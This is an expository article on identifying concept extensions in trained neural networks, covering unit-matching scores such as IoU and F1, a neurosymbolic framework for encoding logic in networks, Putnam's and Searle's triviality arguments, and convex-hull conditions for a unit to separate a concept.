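# Identifying the extensions of concepts in a trained network's internal representations

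## What an extension is and how a match with a network is measured

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. A training procedure sets the rules for computing these numbers by adjusting the program's internal settings, called weights, until the outputs are close enough to the right answers on a set of examples. Researchers who want to know what a trained network has learned often try to match the intermediate numbers to concepts. For example, one number may rise for pictures of dogs and another for sentences about money. The extension of a concept is the set of all things that fall under it, so the extension of "dog" is the set of all dogs. Identifying an extension inside a network means finding an internal quantity that picks out the same set.

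Many people in machine learning expect to be able to identify human concepts in a trained network's internal representations. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, traces this expectation to the argument that networks now do tasks that people use concepts to do, so they must have developed the same concepts, and those concepts must be located in identifiable parts of the network. He accepts some of this argument but rejects the last step, at least where the parts are single units. Whether he is right depends on the evidence and on what counts as a match, and he complains, with some justification, that researchers have been vague about the second.

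### Units, activations and layers

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. A neuron takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and each later layer works on the activations of earlier ones.

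In convolutional networks, designed for images, each neuron connects only to a small neighbourhood of the previous layer. A grid of neurons that share the same weights is called a channel, and it produces a map of activations across the image. Transformers, the design behind current chatbots, take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer's central structure as a residual stream, a list of numbers kept for each token, with each layer adding its output to the list. A neuron in a transformer therefore has one activation per token position.

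Papers use the term "unit" as often as "neuron", and its meaning is deliberately broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that returns a single number for each input. This includes a neuron, a channel, a weighted sum of many neurons, or a feature that a second network has learned to extract from the first one's activations. Even if no neuron matches "dog", some weighted sum of neurons may. An input can also be defined in different ways, such as a whole image, a single pixel, or a token in its surrounding text.

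### Extension and intension

The modern form of the distinction between what a term applies to and what it means comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege. In 1892 he observed that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both designate the planet Venus, yet somebody can learn something from hearing that the morning star is the evening star, and learns nothing from hearing that the morning star is the morning star. The two phrases must therefore differ in something besides what they designate. Frege called this the sense of a phrase, and the thing it designates its reference. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later settled on "intension" for what a term means and "extension" for what it applies to.

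Two different concepts can have the same extension. Bealer's *Intensional entities* gives the example of "creature with a kidney" and "creature with a heart", which are different concepts even though they apply to exactly the same creatures. A set, unlike a concept, is fully determined by its members. Somebody who knows only the extension therefore cannot tell which of Bealer's two concepts it came from.

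According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic*, Carnap in effect treats the intension of a predicate as a function that gives its extension in every possible state of affairs. "Human" and "featherless biped" have the same extension in the actual state of affairs but different extensions in some others, so their intensions differ. "Equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" have the same extension in every possible state, so such a function cannot distinguish them, although their meanings clearly differ.

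This matters in practice for networks because an experimenter can draw or generate pictures of things that do not exist. A unit that is active on every photograph of a person might be responding to "human" or to "featherless biped", and a picture of a plucked chicken would help to decide. No picture helps with the triangles, since every figure that falls under one concept falls under the other. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, therefore distinguishes possessing a concept's extension from possessing its meaning. A network possesses the extension of "cat" if its activation patterns separate cats from everything else. It possesses the meaning to the degree that it also represents inferential relations, for instance that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur.

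Logicians assign extensions by stipulation. The names and predicates of a formal language stand for nothing until somebody supplies an interpretation, which consists of a non-empty domain of objects and an interpretation function. The function assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each one-place predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on classical logic gives the example of a predicate that represents "red", to which the function assigns the set of red members of the domain.

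*Semantics for Predicate Logic* (2004), a Princeton University course handout, gives an example with the domain {α, β, γ}. The name m stands for α, the name o stands for β, and the predicate G has the extension {β}. The sentence "Go" is then true because β is in G's extension, while "Gm" is false because α is not. A one-place predicate on three objects has eight possible extensions, from the empty set to the whole domain, and the interpretation function could have assigned any of them to the letter G.

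### The question as one about sets

A unit in a network comes with no such stipulation. It yields numbers, and a researcher turns the numbers into a set by choosing a cut-off. Write a_u(x) for the activation of unit u on input x, t for the threshold, and D for the domain of inputs under consideration. The unit's activation set is

A = {x in D : a_u(x) > t}.

Let E be the extension of some concept within D. The question is whether A = E. Interpreting a network reverses the logician's task of assigning a set to a symbol, since it starts with the set and looks for the symbol. The extension of "dog" strictly contains animals, but an image network receives only pictures, so E has to be the set of inputs that show a dog.

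The choice of threshold can limit how closely a unit matches a concept. A common practice is to count a unit as active on a fixed share of a dataset, such as the 5 per cent of inputs with the highest activations, which sets the size of the activation set in advance. If dogs appear in 20 per cent of the images, a unit with a 5 per cent share cannot be active on more than a quarter of them, however well it tracks dogs. If a concept appears in only 1 per cent of the images, at least four fifths of the unit's active inputs must lie outside the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues tune the share on a small sample of units, and they suspect that no single share works well for every neuron.

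The domain matters as much. An image network accepts any grid of pixel values, and the vast majority of these look like static to a person. Researchers mostly test on photographs, so an activation set might equal E on those and differ from it elsewhere. The differences can occur very close to ordinary inputs. Freiesleben recalls the well-known panda image that a classifier labels a gibbon after somebody adds noise too faint for people to notice. Results can also vary between ordinary datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), whose work Oikarinen and colleagues discuss, studied neurons in the language model BERT that looked interpretable from their strongest activations on one dataset but seemed to be doing something completely different on another.

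Nobody has the full extension of "dog", so researchers use a reference set R, the finite set of inputs that somebody has counted as falling under the concept. Räz similarly points out that networks learn from partial extensions, in the form of labelled instances, and that labellers rely on what they already know about the concept's meaning. R leaves out everything beyond the dataset, and it can also be wrong about inputs within it. Human raters disagree, and a common rule counts an input as an instance when at least half of them think it is. When researchers produce the positive examples with an image generator and use an ordinary dataset as the negatives, some of those negatives contain the concept, so R misses them. A perfect match with R is therefore evidence for a match with E in the way that a sample is evidence about a population, and the sample may be a poor one.

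Even A = E would establish only part of what people usually mean when they say a network represents a concept. Freiesleben requires coactivation, which is roughly the match between A and E, and also a functional role. Removing or altering the unit must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. A unit could match "dog" on every input and still fail this second condition because the rest of the network doesn't use it.

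### Scoring a partial match

Exact equality is too much to ask of most units, so researchers measure how far the two sets overlap. One can ask what share of the concept's instances the unit is active on, and that is its coverage:

coverage = |A ∩ R| / |R|,

where A now holds only the active inputs in the dataset and the bars stand for the number of members. One can also ask what share of the active inputs fall under the concept, which is the unit's purity:

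purity = |A ∩ R| / |A|.

Either is easy to satisfy alone. A unit that is active on every input has a coverage of 1 for every concept, and a unit that is active on a single picture of a dog has a purity of 1 for "dog". The two combined scores in general use are intersection over union (IoU) and F1:

IoU = |A ∩ R| / |A ∪ R|, F1 = 2|A ∩ R| / (|A| + |R|).

IoU reaches 1 only when the sets are identical, and it never exceeds the lower of coverage and purity. F1 is the harmonic mean of coverage and purity. Oikarinen and colleagues show that F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures rank candidate concepts in the same order. F1 is higher whenever IoU is between 0 and 1. For example, an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67.

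All of these scores ignore inputs that lie outside both sets, which is useful when a concept is rare. If one image in a thousand shows an airplane, a unit that is never active agrees with the airplane labels on 99.9 per cent of the images. The unit would get a high score if that agreement counted.

The six-animal example in Oikarinen and colleagues shows how the scores pull apart. The dataset consists of six images: a dog, a cat, a second dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical unit is active on the two dogs and the cat and inactive on the rest, so A has three members. Four descriptions compete to name the unit. (The F1 column follows from the formula above.)

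| Description | Reference set | Coverage | Purity | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | both dogs | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | the cat | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | both dogs and the cat | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 1 |
| animal | all six | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 0.67 |

Coverage does not distinguish between "dog", "cat" and "pet", because the unit is active on every instance of each. Purity rules out "dog" and "cat" but does not distinguish "pet" from "animal". IoU and F1 are both highest for "pet". The paper uses this result to build sanity checks for scoring methods.

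Oikarinen and colleagues call coverage "precision" and purity "recall", which reverses the usual terms for a detector. If the unit is treated as a detector of pets, its precision is normally the share of its activations that are correct, which is purity, and its recall is the share of real cases that it catches, which is coverage. Oikarinen and colleagues instead treat the description as the predictor. They use a word such as "dog" to predict which images will activate the unit, and they take the unit's actual activity as the truth. They call this choice arbitrary and note that some earlier work made the opposite one, so "precision" may mean different quantities in two papers on the same subject.

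Scores below 1 also depend on which other images are in the dataset. In the table, "dog" beats "animal" by 0.67 to 0.5. Without the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" rises to an IoU of 3/4 while "dog" stays the same, so the order flips although the unit has not changed. Even a perfect score may not single out one concept. On these six images, "pet" and "dog or cat" have the same reference set, so no score can distinguish them unless the dataset also includes another kind of pet, such as a goldfish. When Räz cites the indeterminacy of reference, a thesis of the philosopher W. V. Quine, he is referring to rival readings like these that fit the same evidence.

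### One unit for one concept

Searching for a matching unit makes most sense if the network uses one computing element for each entity. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this scheme local representation. They observed that it is easy to understand and build because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge, and that this had led many people to assume it was the best scheme. They contrasted it with schemes in which elements and entities do not correspond one to one.

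Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define a distributed representation as a many-to-many relationship, such as one between concepts and neurons in which many neurons represent each concept and each neuron helps represent many concepts. The slides compare the term to "moving", presumably because an object moves only relative to something else and a code is distributed only relative to a chosen list of concepts. A distributed code can represent more things with the same number of units. Ten on-off units can represent ten things in a local code, where each unit stands for one thing, but together they can form 1,024 patterns.

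Neuroscientists call the extreme local case a grandmother cell, a single neuron for the concept of one's grandmother. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the term began as a joke, and its most famous supposed example, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", was not a grandmother cell because it also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) argues that an artificial network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give every concept a separate direction at right angles to the others, so concepts end up sharing neurons.

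A one-to-one match can fail because a concept is spread over several units. If one unit is active only on dogs and another only on cats, each has a purity of 1 for "pet" but a coverage below 1, and only the two together give the extension of "pet". Several units may also respond to much the same thing. Freiesleben reports that Bau and colleagues (2017) linked as many as 37 units in the image network ResNet to "airplane", though by a standard he finds surprisingly low. A concept can also be spread across layers. In transfer experiments, Yosinski and colleagues reused trained layers in a new network and held some of them fixed. Fixing only part of a run of middle layers gave worse results than fixing the whole run, which Räz takes as indirect evidence that neighbouring layers carry concepts jointly.

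Other units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. Räz mentions one that responds to both cats and cars. If a dataset holds equal numbers of each and the unit is active on all of them and nothing else, then "cat" has a coverage of 1, a purity of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.5, while "cat or car" scores 1 on all three measures. Whether this unit fails to match a concept therefore depends partly on whether such combinations count as concepts, and the scores don't determine that. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which units became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for every feature, so polysemanticity does not show that a network had too few neurons.

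The unit may also correspond to no human concept. Every activation set is the extension of something in the thin sense that it is a set, but the six images have 64 subsets, and the table has words for only four of them. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different instances, and they explicitly allow concepts that people have no natural description for. Freiesleben gives a plausible example from research on image classifiers, a texture typical of sweaters that predicts sweaters well but that people do not use to recognise them. Räz rightly separates content that people cannot grasp from a failure to represent anything, but a low score against every concept on a list is consistent with either, and also with a list that is too short.

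The last kind of failure comes from context. A unit that is active only on birds in flight has a purity of 1 for "bird" but low coverage, so it looks like a poor bird unit until someone tests it against "flying bird". The problem is common in language. "Bank" may mean a financial institution or the side of a river, depending on the rest of the sentence, so the members of D have to be occurrences of words in context rather than dictionary entries. The effect of a given activation on the network's output can also vary, because it depends on the activations of all the other units in the same layer, which change with the input. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore treat the step from input to activation and the step from activation to output as two separate functions. Their scores concern only the first, but they think an ideal account of a unit would describe both, possibly with a different explanation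 for each.

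## Mapping network states onto interpretations of a logical language

A logician stipulates what each symbol of a formal language stands for. Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning systems, have to make a similar assignment for networks, because they write logical rules into networks before training and try to recover rules from them afterwards. For decades, each method had its own account of what it means for a network to contain a rule. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) proposed one definition that covers a large share of these methods. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) restates the definition and connects its main weakness to an old problem in the philosophy of mind. The definition helps with identifying extensions because it lists the choices someone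 must make before a claim that a network represents something can be true or false.

### States, interpretations and the encoding map

The state of a network is the list of its neurons' values at one moment. Two neurons that can each be on (1) or off (0) have four possible states. An update rule N takes each state to the next. In the simplest networks, a neuron adds its weighted inputs to a constant called its bias and turns on if the total is zero or more.

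Propositional logic is the simplest logical language. Its smallest parts are atoms, which are whole statements such as "it is raining", and an interpretation makes each atom true or false. A knowledge base L is a set of sentences built from atoms. A model of L is an interpretation that makes every sentence of L true; this sense of "model" is unrelated to the one in "language model". Mod(L) denotes the set of all models of L.

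The encoding map i assigns a set of interpretations to each network state. It has to be a set because a state usually determines truth values for only part of the language. If one neuron stands for A and another for B, the state (0,1) makes A false and B true but leaves an unrelated atom C open, so i maps (0,1) to the set of all interpretations in which A is false and B is true.

The mapping uses only the states where a network ends up, not those it passes through on the way. Let N^t(x) be the state that follows x after t updates. A state x belongs to the set X_inf if, for some starting state x₀, N^t(x₀) approaches x along an infinite sequence of times t₁ < t₂ < .... If the network has finitely many states, X_inf contains the states that it keeps returning to. In a feed-forward network, where signals travel one way from input to output, X_inf contains the pairs of an input and the output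 it produces. d'Avila Garcez and Odense call the members of X_inf stable states and exclude networks that never settle into such a set.

Each stable state contributes a set of interpretations, and an aggregation function, Agg, combines these into one set:

M_N = Agg({i(x) : x in X_inf}).

In all the worked cases, Agg is union or intersection. Both papers describe M_N as the network's beliefs, but the mathematics does not depend on that word. Two definitions relate M_N to a knowledge base L. The network is a neural model of L if M_N is not empty and every member of M_N is a model of L. It is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, M_N determines exactly what L entails, meaning that for every other knowledge base L', L entails L' if and only if M_N lies inside Mod(L'). The usual way to prove this is to show that M_N equals Mod(L). Odense and d'Avila Garcez do not require equality because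 some knowledge bases in richer logics have too many models to form a set.

### A network for "A if and only if B"

Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate the definitions with a network of two neurons. Each has a bias of 2, a connection of weight −1 to itself and one of weight −1.5 to the other. If both are off, each receives a total of 2 and turns on. If both are on, each receives 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and turns off. If only one is on, it receives 2 − 1 = 1 and the other receives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so both are on at the next step.

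| State | Next state | Interpretations assigned by i | In X_inf? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1,1) | A false, B false | yes |
| (0,1) | (1,1) | A false, B true | no |
| (1,0) | (1,1) | A true, B false | no |
| (1,1) | (0,0) | A true, B true | yes |

From any starting state, the network ends up alternating between (0,0) and (1,1). Neither state is stable in the everyday sense, since the network leaves it immediately, but both recur forever. The paper compares this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see first as one cube and then as another.

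With union as the aggregation function, M_N contains every interpretation in which A and B are both false or both true. These are exactly the models of "A if and only if B", so the network is a semantic encoding of that sentence. With intersection, and the same weights and map, an interpretation in M_N would have to make A and B both false and also both true. No interpretation does, so M_N is empty and the network is not a neural model of anything. Union is appropriate here because each stable state describes one complete situation that the sentence allows.

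The example also shows how the two definitions differ. Every interpretation in M_N makes "if A then B" true, so the network is a neural model of that weaker sentence. But the network is not a semantic encoding of the sentence, because every interpretation in M_N also makes "if B then A" true, which does not follow from "if A then B".

### One neuron per atom, or one pattern per object

The map in this example belongs to a class that the two papers call neurons-as-atoms. Each atom has its own neuron, whose value gives the atom's truth value. Much of the early work on logic in networks used such maps. In predicate logic they can require too many neurons, because applying a predicate to each object yields a separate atom. A knowledge base that mentions n atoms needs at least n neurons, so no finite network can cover an infinite domain with such a map.

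The alternative, distributed atoms, uses some neurons to indicate the object and another to give the truth value. An example from Odense and d'Avila Garcez has four objects, a, b, c and d, and two one-place predicates, R₁ and R₂. Two input neurons encode the object, with (1,1) for a, (1,0) for b, (0,1) for c and (0,0) for d. Two output neurons give the truth values of R₁ and R₂ for that object, and the weights turn both on whenever at least one input neuron is on. The network has four stable states, one per object, and each fixes only two of the eight atoms. Intersecting the sets of interpretations compatible with each state leaves a single interpretation, in which R₁ and R₂ both have the extension {a, b, c}. Taking the union would be useless, since it would keep the 175 of 256 possible interpretations that match the network on at least one object.

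d'Avila Garcez and Odense apply the same idea to pictures. A network receives two images of handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey values, and its output neuron should turn on if the first digit is smaller than the second. The language has one two-place predicate, "<", and its variables range over images. When somebody feeds in a particular pair, the network's state settles whether "<" holds of that pair and says nothing about other pairs. The intersection over all possible inputs is one interpretation, and in it

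extension of "<" = {(x, y) : the output neuron is on for the pair (x, y)}.

This is the output neuron's activation set over the domain of all pairs of images. The neuron matches the predicate perfectly, but only because the map defines the predicate that way. A network with random weights would also give "<" an extension, and its output neuron would match it just as well. Determining whether the extension is related to the order of the numbers requires something outside the network, such as labelled pairs or the sentence that no image is smaller than itself. The extension also includes pairs of images that look like static, and nobody has a view on which image in such a pair is smaller.

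"Distributed" has a narrower meaning in this framework than it did for Hinton and colleagues. A pattern over many neurons identifies the object, but a single neuron gives the predicate's truth value, so the concept is still coded locally.

### What happens to hidden units

Both neurons in the first example carried meaning. Most networks also have hidden neurons, which by design carry no meaning in this framework. The framework divides neurons into visible and hidden, and it requires i to assign the same set of interpretations to any two states that differ only in their hidden neurons. A hidden neuron can influence which visible states the network reaches, but it has no extension of its own.

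A four-neuron network from the same two papers shows how much this mapping can leave out. It encodes three rules: C is true if A is, C is true if B is, and A is true. Neurons A, B and C stand for the atoms, and the fourth neuron, h, is hidden. A always turns on because of its bias, and B always turns off. Neuron h turns on exactly when A or B was on one step earlier, and C turns on when h was. Anyone who looked at the wiring would label h "A or B". d'Avila Garcez and Odense grant that a hidden unit can sometimes be interpreted from its neighbours in this way, but their definition does not include this step.

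The same gap exists in their treatment of transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) had shown that a logic with a quantifier meaning "for more than half of the positions" can describe what transformers compute when they classify strings. For example, a sentence in this logic can pick out the strings with more b's than a's, such as the three-letter strings abb, bab, bba and bbb. Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that a transformer is a semantic encoding of such a description. This is a strong result about extensions, since it gives a formula for the set of inputs on which the output is positive. But it treats everything between input and output as hidden, and that is where people look for concepts such as "dog" or "bank".

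Other formal approaches also leave the interpretation of hidden neurons unspecified. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) represents models as diagrams of connected processes and defines an interpretation as a partial map from parts of the diagram to human concepts. For example, the map may assign the concept of brightness to a variable, "dark" to its value 0 and "bright" to its value 1. The map is partial because many variables have no entry. Tull and colleagues observe that for most opaque models, only the inputs and outputs have a concrete interpretation. An analyst can always declare a hidden neuron visible and extend the map to it, but it is difficult to say what would make one way of extending the map better than another.

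### Fidelity

Trained networks rarely satisfy a knowledge base exactly, so the framework adds a score called fidelity. A fidelity measure takes a network, an encoding map, an aggregation function and a knowledge base, and returns a number between 0 and 1, which must be 1 if and only if the network is a neural model of the knowledge base. Several measures meet this condition.

One choice uses probability. d'Avila Garcez and Odense imagine three output neurons for the atoms Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ with values 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which they read as independent probabilities that the atoms are true. The knowledge base says that Y₁ and Y₂ are true and Y₃ is false. The fidelity is the probability of that combination:

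0.4 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.192.

Another choice uses fuzzy logic, in which sentences have degrees of truth, and scores the network by its worst case. Suppose a knowledge base requires "A or B" to be true to degree at least 0.75 and "not A or not B" to degree at least 0.5. The two-neuron network falls short of the first requirement by 0.75 when both neurons are off, and of the second by 0.5 when both are on. Its fidelity is 1 minus the larger shortfall, or 0.25.

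Classification accuracy is also a form of fidelity. The papers turn a labelled training set into a knowledge base with one sentence per label, such as "image 17 is a cat", and the network's accuracy is its fidelity to that knowledge base. Unlike IoU, accuracy counts agreement on inputs outside both of the sets being compared, so it overstates how well a network captures rare concepts.

Every fidelity score also depends on the map. In the probability example, swapping the neurons assigned to Y₁ and Y₃ lowers the score from 0.192 to 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072 without changing the network. We therefore can't tell which score is correct unless we know which assignment is correct.

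### Why unrestricted maps prove nothing

The problem is worse if the map i can be any function. Suppose a network always ends in the same state, and L is any consistent knowledge base, such as the rules of chess. If i maps the final state to Mod(L), then M_N equals Mod(L) wherever i maps the other states, so the network is a semantic encoding of the rules of chess with a fidelity of 1. Under another map, the same network encodes the axioms of geometry. A network with several stable states can also encode any consistent L, because i can map all of those states to Mod(L).

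d'Avila Garcez and Odense recognise this as a version of an argument by the philosopher John Searle. Searle was attacking the idea that the mind is a computer program. He claimed that the wall behind him implements Wordstar, an early word processor, because a large enough wall has enough changing physical states for somebody to pair them with the states of the program. If walls run Wordstar, then "the brain runs a program" says nothing special about brains. Odense and d'Avila Garcez cite a related argument by Hilary Putnam, who held that under a suitable pairing of states every physical system implements every automaton, an automaton being an abstract machine that moves between states by fixed rules.

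The choice of map matters even when the device is simple and the maps are sensible. d'Avila Garcez and Odense mention a small network from Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022) that computes either "or" or "and" depending on how one groups its states. Similarly, a unit could have a high value when both of its inputs are on, a medium value when one is, and a low value when neither is. The unit computes "or" if medium counts as active and "and" if it counts as inactive. An analyst who moves a unit's threshold makes the same choice, and can change the unit's activation set from the extension of one concept to that of another.

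### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam's permutation argument, which is about reference, bears on extensions more directly than his argument about automata. He directed it against the view that words have a fixed relation to a world independent of how anybody represents it. In *Realism and Reason* (1977) he wrote that anyone with this view needs "a determinate relation of reference" between terms and pieces of the world. The argument was meant to show that the truth of sentences doesn't determine such a relation.

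In the Princeton handout's example, the domain is {α, β, γ}, m stands for α, o stands for β, and the predicate G has the extension {β}. If we replace α by β, β by γ and γ by α throughout, m stands for β, o stands for γ, and G has the extension {γ}. "Go" is still true and "Gm" is still false. Every other sentence of the language also keeps its truth value, because the replacement applies to the names and the predicates alike. Knowing only which sentences are true is therefore not enough to tell the two interpretations apart, although G has a different extension in each.

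Putnam extended the argument to cover the obvious reply, which is to bring in other possible situations, as Carnap did with intensions. He defined a word "cat*" that applies to cherries in any situation where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, and to cats where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree. "Mat*" applies to trees in the first kind of situation and to mats in the second. In all other situations, the two words apply to things that make "a cat* is on a mat*" false. This sentence is true in exactly the same situations as "a cat is on a mat", even though in many of them its words refer to cherries and trees. Putnam rejected the conclusion that our word "cat" might refer to cherries and, according to PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, took its absurdity as a refutation of the realist view.

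The triviality problem concerns the step from a network's states to interpretations. The permutation argument would still apply even if that step were secure, because a knowledge base constrains only which sentences are true. Jody Azzouni notes that Putnam always introduced his permutation arguments by discussing constraints on reference, and that the theoretical constraints, which are sentences with fixed truth values, do little on their own to fix reference. A network that perfectly satisfies a knowledge base has met only this kind of constraint.

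David Lewis (1984) gave the best-known reply in *Putnam's Paradox*. A realist may say that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this claim is one more sentence, and that its word "cause" can be reinterpreted along with the rest. Lewis objected that the constraint is the causal relation itself, not a sentence about it. He also held that some classes of things are more natural than others, and that a word refers to a natural class where one fits. On this view, cats are a better candidate for the referent of "cat" than the shifting mixture of cats and cherries.

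Lewis's first point applies well to networks. In the digit network, the grey values of a picture set the values of the input neurons, and relabelling in a logical language doesn't change that, so permuting the images does not give a serious alternative interpretation of the inputs. His second point is harder to use because nobody has a list of the natural classes of images, and the texture that helps a classifier recognise sweaters may be natural for the network but not for people.

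### Restricting the map

Philosophers who think brains compute have answered Searle by ruling out arbitrary pairings of states. D'Avila Garcez and Odense describe three such answers.

On the semantic view, attributed to Oron Shagrir, the states that matter are those that carry information about the outside world. This excludes the wall, because its molecules carry no information about documents or keystrokes. The view also works well for the visible neurons of a trained network. In the digit network, the input neurons carry information about pixel brightness, and the output neuron's role is clear from the training labels. Anyone who interprets the same states as chess has to ignore both facts. The view is less helpful for a hidden unit, because it assumes we already know what the unit carries information about, which is the question in dispute.

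Marcin Miłkowski's mechanistic view asks for more structure. The parts of the physical system must stand in relations that preserve those between the parts of the computation. Odense and d'Avila Garcez have a theorem that makes part of this precise for logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules. Let T be the operation that applies all the rules once to an interpretation. Among the theorem's conditions is the equation

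i(N(x)) = T(i(x)),

which says that one can update the network and then interpret it, or interpret it and then apply the rules, with the same result. In the four-neuron network for A, B and C, two updates correspond to one application of the rules, since the signal has to pass through h. The equation then holds from all sixteen states, including those that the network never returns to. A map that somebody invents to fit only the final state will usually fail this test.

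But the equation is not sufficient. The three rules have a single model, in which A and C are true and B is false, and applying the rules to that model returns it unchanged. A map that sends every state to this model therefore also satisfies the equation, and would do so for any other network. Excluding it requires the other half of the mechanistic view, that separate parts of the network correspond to separate parts of the program. Neurons-as-atoms maps meet this requirement. If the two neurons stand for different atoms and their two values for different truth values, the two-neuron network always encodes a sentence of the form "P if and only if Q". The wiring does not determine whether P is about rain or the price of copper. Odense and d'Avila Garcez in effect prove this in general. If a network encodes a knowledge base, it also encodes any logically equivalent relabelling, provided the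 relabelled map is permitted. A similar triviality result affects attempts to align networks with algorithms by intervention.

The answer that most interests d'Avila Garcez and Odense is Nicholas Shea's, which requires that the computation benefit the organism. A computation that helps to find food meets this requirement, but Wordstar in somebody's brain would not, because it would make no difference to how that person deals with the world. Training gives networks a rough counterpart to this benefit. It adjusted the digit network's weights according to whether the outputs agreed with the labels, and interpreting the network in terms of chess does not help explain those adjustments. Benefit can also be measured. Suppose that training without a piece of background knowledge produces a network that satisfies it half the time. If the knowledge is true and adding it only eliminates the outcomes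 that don't satisfy it, the chance of arriving at the correct interpretation doubles. However, d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that adding knowledge may do more than eliminate those outcomes, because extra sentences can change the training objective in unpredictable ways.

Benefit does not guarantee the intended meaning either. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) studied reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies its background knowledge and performs well, but its symbols have unintended meanings. Suppose the knowledge base contains only the rule that an alarm should sound if there is smoke or heat. A network whose "smoke" neuron responds to heat and whose "heat" neuron responds to smoke will sound the alarm in all the right cases. The neurons' extensions are swapped, but the benefit is the same as if they were correct. A finite set of examples usually allows many more such alternatives.

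d'Avila Garcez and Odense acknowledge that nobody has yet produced a general set of conditions under which an encoding map is relevant to a dataset. Their own examples avoid the problem because the designers chose the inputs, the outputs and the language together. That is a reasonable defence for a network built or trained around a known set of symbols. It does not extend to units whose role emerged in training, since no designer's choice fixes what they stand for. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest continuity as one possible requirement, so that small changes in a network's state would correspond to small changes in the interpretation. This would exclude some artificial maps on networks with real-valued activations. It would exclude none on the two-neuron network, whose four states are isolated points, so that every map on them is continuous.

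## Geometric conditions for one unit to match one concept

A hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, which limits the sets of inputs that can form its activation set. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which concepts fit within this limit. They treat a concept as its extension, the set of data points it applies to, and ask when the activation set of one unit, or of several units together, can equal that set. In this approach, hidden units have extensions of their own, unlike in the framework of Odense and d'Avila Garcez, and researchers do not have to choose an encoding map.

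The units here belong to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. The basic geometry is the same for any unit that is active when a weighted sum plus a bias exceeds zero. A layer of 768 neurons turns each input into 768 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in 768-dimensional space. The extension of "dog" becomes the set E of points produced by pictures of dogs. If a picture of a dog and a picture of a wolf produce the same point, no unit that takes its input from this layer can distinguish them.

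### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang and colleagues define three levels of match, and all of them apply to groups of units as well as to single ones. A group counts as active on an input only when every unit in it is active. (Their own word for such a group is "unit".)

A group detects a concept if it is active on all of the concept's points, which means its coverage is 1. It separates the concept if it is also inactive on every other point in the data. It approximates the concept if it matches the concept over the whole space, including regions with no data, to within a small error.

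A group can go wrong by missing points of the concept or by including points from outside it. If μ(S) is the share of the data in a set S, and A is the group's activation set, the two errors are

missing = μ(E \ A), contamination = μ(A \ E),

where E \ A is the part of E outside A. They determine F1:

F1 = 1 − (missing + contamination) / (μ(E) + μ(A)).

Approximation error is also the sum of these two parts, but it uses a different weighting, ν, which can give weight to empty regions. The analyst has to choose ν carefully, because if it is spread smoothly over the space, a finite set of example points has no weight, and a unit that is never active gets an error of zero.

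### What flat boundaries can separate

The points where a unit's weighted sum plus bias is zero form a flat boundary, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The unit is active on only one side of this boundary. Which sets of inputs it can separate depends on their convex hulls. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region that contains the set and every straight segment between two points of the region. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

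One unit can separate a concept from the rest of the data if and only if the concept's hull does not meet the hull of everything else, edges included. A unit's score at a point between two others is a weighted average of their scores, so a unit that is active on two points is active everywhere between them. A unit that is active on all of the concept's points is therefore active on their whole hull. By the same argument, a unit that is inactive on all other points is inactive on their whole hull. If the hulls shared a point, the unit would have to be both active and inactive there. If the hulls do not meet, the boundary can be placed at right angles to the shortest segment between them, through its midpoint.

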